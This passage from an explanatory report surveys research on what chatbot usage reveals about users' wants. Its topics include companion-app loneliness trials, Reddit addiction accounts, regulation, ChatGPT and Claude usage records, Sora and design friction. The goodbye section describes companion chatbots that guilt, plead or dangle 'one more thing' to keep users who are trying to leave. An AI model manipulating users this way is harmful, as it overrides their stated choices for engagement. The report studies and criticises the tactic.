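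Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replied that this pattern suggests an addictive technology, because a person who wakes up lonely again will go back for more. The finding alone doesn't show that, since the effect of eating dinner also wears off by the next day. Epstein would have a stronger case if people woke up lonelier than they would have been without the chatbot, but a week is probably too short to find out. De Freitas points out that he tested what the technology can do, and that a company selling an app may have other incentives.

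*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, run for MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, loneliness fell slightly, but people socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

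People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers controlled for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. A marriage breaking down in the second week, for example, could have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to feel lonelier.

The random assignment to text or voice is better evidence, and it doesn't suggest that more use always means more dependence. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text, but they were less dependent at the end of the study after Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent. The advantages of voice shrank among heavier users.

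Few participants resembled devoted users of companion apps. They averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and most had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how months of long nightly conversations might change what someone wants.

### Replies to people who are leaving

A goodbye is useful to study because the user has just said what she wants to do. De Freitas and his co-authors had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. The researchers judged 37.4 per cent of the replies on five of the apps to be manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no such replies, so a companion can evidently work without them. Apps can make similar appeals when people close their accounts.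 According to UBC, Character.AI warns users on its deletion page that they will lose the love and the memories they shared.

To measure the effects, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and an invented app's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

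| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking longest, for an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 after an ordinary farewell, and it didn't increase their intention to stop using the app. A likely reason, Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, is that people often recognise guilt and coercion and guard against them. A company that A/B tested its farewells would probably choose the hint. If people act on their stated intentions, retention wouldn't reveal a problem either.

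In a follow-up experiment, the hint raised people's curiosity from about 52 to 68 out of 100 after a 15-minute chat, but how much they expected to enjoy the rest of the conversation stayed at about 57. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, and many seemed to be replying out of politeness.

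The effect on real users may be smaller. The researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave, and most people would answer a friend who said there was one more thing. An extra 82 seconds is also not much, and users might learn to ignore the hint after a few nights. The experiments are good evidence that engagement can rise without any gain in enjoyment, but they were too short to test whether such replies change what people want.

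### Users who regret the change

Some users say their wants changed. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, searched Reddit for terms such as "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence". They kept 334 posts and comments from 14 forums, all by people describing their own addictive use of chatbots. One person had loved playing a character in invented worlds and eventually lost interest in anything else. Another sometimes cried about spending so much time on something imaginary, but kept going back because it felt good.

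Most of the entries the researchers could classify involved role-play (125) or emotional attachment to a chatbot (86), and 13 involved endless questions and answers. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55 per cent described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32 per cent described conflict with the rest of life, and 23 per cent described being unable to cut down. AI addiction isn't yet a clinical diagnosis.

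These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers looked for people who had it. An app that harms one user in ten and an app that harms one in 100,000 could both produce 334 such posts, if the second had enough users. People who are happy with their companions have little reason to write about addiction.

The posts also cannot show that chatbots caused the trouble. In 22 of the role-play entries, people mentioned that they daydreamed so much that it interfered with their lives. At least one had daydreamed this much long before trying a chatbot, but said the app made it far worse. Another user credited a chatbot with helping them work through trauma and seek medical help.

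Still, the posts are direct evidence that some people come to disapprove of how their use has changed them. Kanwal and Tran's test would catch these cases, but both the test and a search for posts about addiction would miss someone who lost interest in everything else and didn't mind.

### Rules on companion design

California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human if they might reasonably think it is. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

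China adopted rules on human-like chatbots in 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It prohibited companies from designing chatbots with the goal of making users dependent or replacing their social contact, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It also required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

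One objection is that such rules override adults' choices. Someone who finds comfort in a chatbot, and knows what it is, may not want to be interrupted. The loneliest people got the most relief in De Freitas's study, so restrictions could harm them the most. And if a regulator dismisses their preference for the app as adaptive, they may have no way to prove otherwise.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A rule against obstructing users who want to leave doesn't overrule them, because it protects a choice they have just made. A reminder takes a moment and leaves the decision to the user. A ban on designing companions to make people dependent is more intrusive, since some adults knowingly want an attachment. Regulators may also struggle to distinguish such companions from ones that people simply like.

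A companion app could ask new users, before they become attached to it, how much time they want to spend on it and whether it should encourage them to see friends. It could then show them their answers every few months and let them change them. A user who asked in January to be encouraged to see friends could still choose the chatbot over them in June, but she would be reminded of her January answer.

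## What ChatGPT usage records can say about what to build

Companionship accounts for very little of ChatGPT use. In the largest published study, 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent were games or role play. At June 2025 traffic levels, 1.9 per cent is still about 50 million messages a day. But a company that uses its records to decide what to build will mostly see email drafts, requests for advice and factual questions.

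For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. They covered only consumer accounts, free and paid, and left out people who said they were under 18, had opted out of sharing their messages for training, or weren't logged in, as well as accounts that had since been closed or banned. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI.

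None of the researchers read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into categories, using the ten messages before it as context because a request for "10 more" is unclear on its own. To compare occupations, the researchers matched about 130,000 users to job records in a system that ran only approved calculations and hid results for any group of fewer than 100 people.

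Automated sorting works better for some questions than for others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked similar labels by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the software scored 0.82 at telling work, coursework and personal use apart, but 0.55 at telling whether people were asking for information, wanted something done or were expressing themselves.

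Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 to 73 per cent, even though work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Other messages grew eightfold. The work share kept falling until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) describes the next three months as in line with past trends.

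Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift came mainly from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, not from new users with different interests. But some of those users may have moved their work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and warns that it probably understates business and technical use. If a lawyer starts drafting her letters on her firm's account, the data will include only her personal use, even though she uses ChatGPT for work as much as before.

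Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a similar series called the Economic Index. In the June 2026 edition, personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends (Anthropic, 2026). This is well below ChatGPT's 73 per cent, but Anthropic counts conversations instead of messages, counts coursework separately, and includes Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The two companies also attract different people. Programming made up 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages, while an earlier Anthropic report found that Claude's most common tasks were mostly coding. A builder with only one company's records would get a distorted idea of what people want from AI.

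### What a builder could infer

The records are most useful for finding out what people are trying to do. The table below shows how the mix of ChatGPT messages changed over a year. Total messages grew more than fivefold in that time, so the last column multiplies the change in each share by five to give a rough estimate of each category's growth.

| Topic | Share, July 2024 | Share a year later | Approximate growth in messages |
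|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 5 times |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 3 times |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 9 times |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 2 times |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | 18 times |

In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. They pasted their own drafts into a chat window and presumably copied the results back out, which suggests an unmet need for an editor that marks its changes in the original document.

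Timing can also suggest what to build. Requests to Claude for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. That is rather late to go shopping, so the recipe team might build a tool that suggests recipes based on what is already in the fridge.

A builder could also look for tasks that bring people back. Somebody who asks for a dinner idea every Tuesday is probably getting something useful, but a person who asks four times how to fix the same tap probably isn't, as with the repeated searches on Bing. So the builder has to check both how often people return and whether the problem changes between visits.

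Willingness to pay is harder to infer. A subscription shows that the whole package is worth at least its price to the subscriber, but not which task she is paying for. The survey estimates of what AI tools are worth to Americans don't separate the value by task either. Anthropic's records show how much computing each task uses, which tends to rise with the wages of the people who normally do it. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as much computing as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A short answer about whether two drugs are safe together may be worth more than a long report.

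### Products that nobody offered

Behaviour reveals a preference only among the options people have. In July 2024, when ChatGPT didn't yet have a good image generator, 2 per cent of messages involved images and other media. The following spring OpenAI released a much better image generator. Use jumped, and after the novelty wore off it stayed well above its old level. A builder relying on the 2024 figure could have wrongly concluded that people had little interest in making pictures with ChatGPT.

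The product also affects how people do the same task. When people write a blog post or article with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool built for programmers, the median is one instruction. People who choose Claude Code are presumably more comfortable handing work over, so the product doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, someone who studied only the chat records might conclude that writers want a long conversation, even though some may only want the finished article.

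*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the whole industry. It argues that the chatbot is one of many ways to present AI, and that companies have converged on it for reasons other than users' needs. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer where a search engine would show several sources. Alternatives include sliders, adjustable simulations, and tools that do one defined job inside existing software. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) likewise traces the single-voice chatbot to help desks, messaging apps and search engines, and proposes interfaces that show several perspectives.

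Ghosh and colleagues cite a popular post by the writer Joanna Maciejewska, who wanted AI to do her laundry and dishes so that she could do art and writing, not the other way round. Chat records would not reveal this wish, because there is no point in asking ChatGPT to do the dishes, but it can turn up in a survey. When Anthropic asked Claude users what they hoped for in ten years, just over half mentioned automating the tedious parts of their jobs.

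By July 2025, 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, although search engines and specialised software were already available. This is good evidence that many people prefer ChatGPT to what they had before, at least for some tasks, but we can learn very little from it about tools that don't exist yet. Ghosh and colleagues don't test the alternatives either, and some of the harms they describe, such as data centres' use of water, could continue if people used sliders to control the same models. They also accept that conversation suits some people particularly well, including language learners and people with certain disabilities. To find out whether users would prefer something else, a company would have to build it and let a random group try it.

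### People who never came and people who left

Chatterji and colleagues report that daily messages per weekly user have risen within every group of people who signed up at the same time. They attribute this to better models and to people gradually finding new uses. But people who stop using ChatGPT drop out of this average, which can raise it.

Suppose 100 people sign up. Half send 2 messages a day and half send 10, an average of 6. If 40 of the light users leave, the remaining 60 people average 8.7, though nobody is using the product more. The loss would show up in the total, which would fall from 600 messages a day to 520.

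Total usage by ChatGPT's earliest users fell somewhat during 2023 but later rose to its highest level yet, so the growth isn't just an effect of light users leaving. It could still come from a fairly small number of enthusiasts. The sample also excludes the contents of closed accounts, which might explain why people left.

Claude's records raise a similar question. PPC Land reports that people who have used Claude for six months or more succeed in their conversations more often than newer users, even on the same kinds of task and with the same model. They may have learned to ask better questions, or the people for whom Claude worked badly may have given up before six months. Following everyone who joined in one month, including those who quit, would help separate these explanations.

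Surveys of users have the same gap. Of about 9,700 people in Anthropic's survey, 86 per cent said AI made them faster at work. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, and it says the sample doesn't represent the general population. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent were women. A builder who wanted to know why some nurses or lorry drivers don't use Claude would have to ask them.

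### When the employer chooses the tool

A consumer who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but an employee may have to continue because her employer has bought it and expects her to use it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a practice called "tokenmaxxing", in which workers have an incentive to use AI as much as possible, whether or not it improves their work. If a company ranks its staff by how much they use a chatbot, their usage mostly reflects a desire to keep their jobs rather than how useful they find it.

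The buyer and the user can also want different things from a product that works well. Suppose a chatbot saves a clerk 40 minutes a day and her manager fills the time with more forms. The company gains and will renew the contract, but the clerk does more forms for the same pay and may lose the part of the job she was learning from. Renewal is good evidence of what the manager wants, but a builder who cares about the clerk needs to ask her separately what she wants, preferably without her manager seeing the answer.

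Use is more informative without such pressure. If an employee pays for a chatbot herself and uses it at work although nobody has told her to, she probably finds it helpful. The usage studies can't isolate such people, because a consumer account doesn't show what the user's employer expects.

### Sora and the six-month question

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos, and promised to judge it by more than how much people used it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for using Sora. He said that if they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would close the service.

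This is a reflective preference, tested by people's judgement in hindsight, and few companies have publicly committed to such a demanding test. Early behaviour looked excellent, with more than a million downloads in under five days, even though people needed an invitation to use the app. Downloads then fell sharply over the winter, and outside estimates suggested few people kept using it for even a month.

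In March 2026, almost six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Press reports linked the decision to the cost of computing and a shift towards business products. So the closure doesn't show that users had come to see the app as a mistake, and even the earliest users had barely had time to do so.

The early downloads were evidence of curiosity, and low retention is reasonable evidence that most people found little reason to return. But high retention alone wouldn't have met Altman's standard either.

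The answer would also have depended on whom OpenAI asked. Suppose 1,000 people try an app, 950 leave within a month, and 40 of the 50 who stay are glad they joined. A survey of current users would find 80 per cent satisfied. If only a tenth of those who left feel better off for having tried it, the figure for everyone is 13.5 per cent. (Most of the others may feel that it made no difference, which is a failure by Altman's standard but hardly a harm.)

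Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, a few days before Sora. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg described its results in more ordinary terms, telling investors that retention looked good and use was growing quickly. That may well be a better commercial result than Sora's, but Vibes began inside the Meta AI app, which people could open for other reasons. Retention and growth also don't show what users would say about the time they spent watching.

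### Time spent and advertising

OpenAI has also said that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. In August 2025 it wrote that it cared more about whether people left having done what they came to do. This is a sensible aim for a chatbot, since a quick answer is often the best one. In the same statement, it said it also paid attention to whether people came back each day, week or month, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful.

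The figures OpenAI publishes largely measure use, such as the 18 billion messages a week that Chatterji and colleagues report for July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of their paper, attributes rising activity to people discovering the product's benefits. That may often be true, but people may also send more messages out of habit or to correct bad answers, and activity figures don't separate these causes.

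Advertising gives the company a more direct reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, at $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to PPC Land. At that price each view brings in 6 cents, so a user who sees one more advert a day brings in about $22 more a year. Axios points out that the shift towards personal use could help the advertising business.

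None of this shows that OpenAI has broken its promise, because a company can earn more when people use its product more without making time spent a target. But this also means outsiders have little way to check the promise from published data. The data would be more useful if it included how often people finished what they came to do, how many messages it took, and whether OpenAI had rejected any changes that increased use but made those results worse.

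### Chatbots that make people do more of the work

An easy-to-use product can also leave people with less of something they value. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that AI help made writing feel easier but left people feeling less ownership of the result. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) deliberately made a chatbot harder to use. They asked 24 people to write eight short paragraphs each: one with an ordinary chatbot, one with no chatbot, and six with versions that added an obstacle.

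All six obstacles increased effort, the time taken and the sense of ownership. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their sense of ownership at 2.00 on average with the ordinary chatbot. The table shows how much higher the average was in the other conditions.

| Condition | Increase in ownership |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | +2.71 |
| Chatbot only asks questions | +2.25 |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | +1.92 |
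| Replies are one sentence long | +1.38 |
| Replies disappear after 15 seconds and can't be copied | +1.21 |
| User drafts an answer before seeing the reply | +1.04 |
| Replies are visible only while the user holds down four keys | +1.00 |

With most of the obstacles, people also remembered more of what they had written, especially when the chatbot only asked questions. But people felt the most ownership when they wrote without a chatbot, which was also faster than writing with any of the obstacles. If ownership were all that mattered, it would be best not to use a chatbot at all. A better argument for the obstacles is that they may help people think of things they would have missed alone, but the experiment didn't measure whether the paragraphs were any better.

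Some people found the questions helpful. One participant, who already knew what to argue, was frustrated at getting more questions instead of supporting information. Another got around the 20-word rule by typing long strings of repeated letters. The study was small, and the researchers chose the topics, so participants had little reason to care whether the words were their own. Friction is one remedy, but *Who Owns the Text?* found that matching the AI's suggestions to the writer's style also restored some of the sense of ownership, without adding effort.

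Usage records would be a poor way to choose between these designs. People sent an average of 6.0 messages when each reply was one sentence long, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot. A company that counted messages couldn't tell from that increase whether people were thinking harder or just trying to get a paragraph one sentence at a time. It would do better to let users choose how much friction they want before they start. A student practising for an exam may want a chatbot that only asks questions, while someone writing to her landlord probably just wants the chatbot to write the letter.
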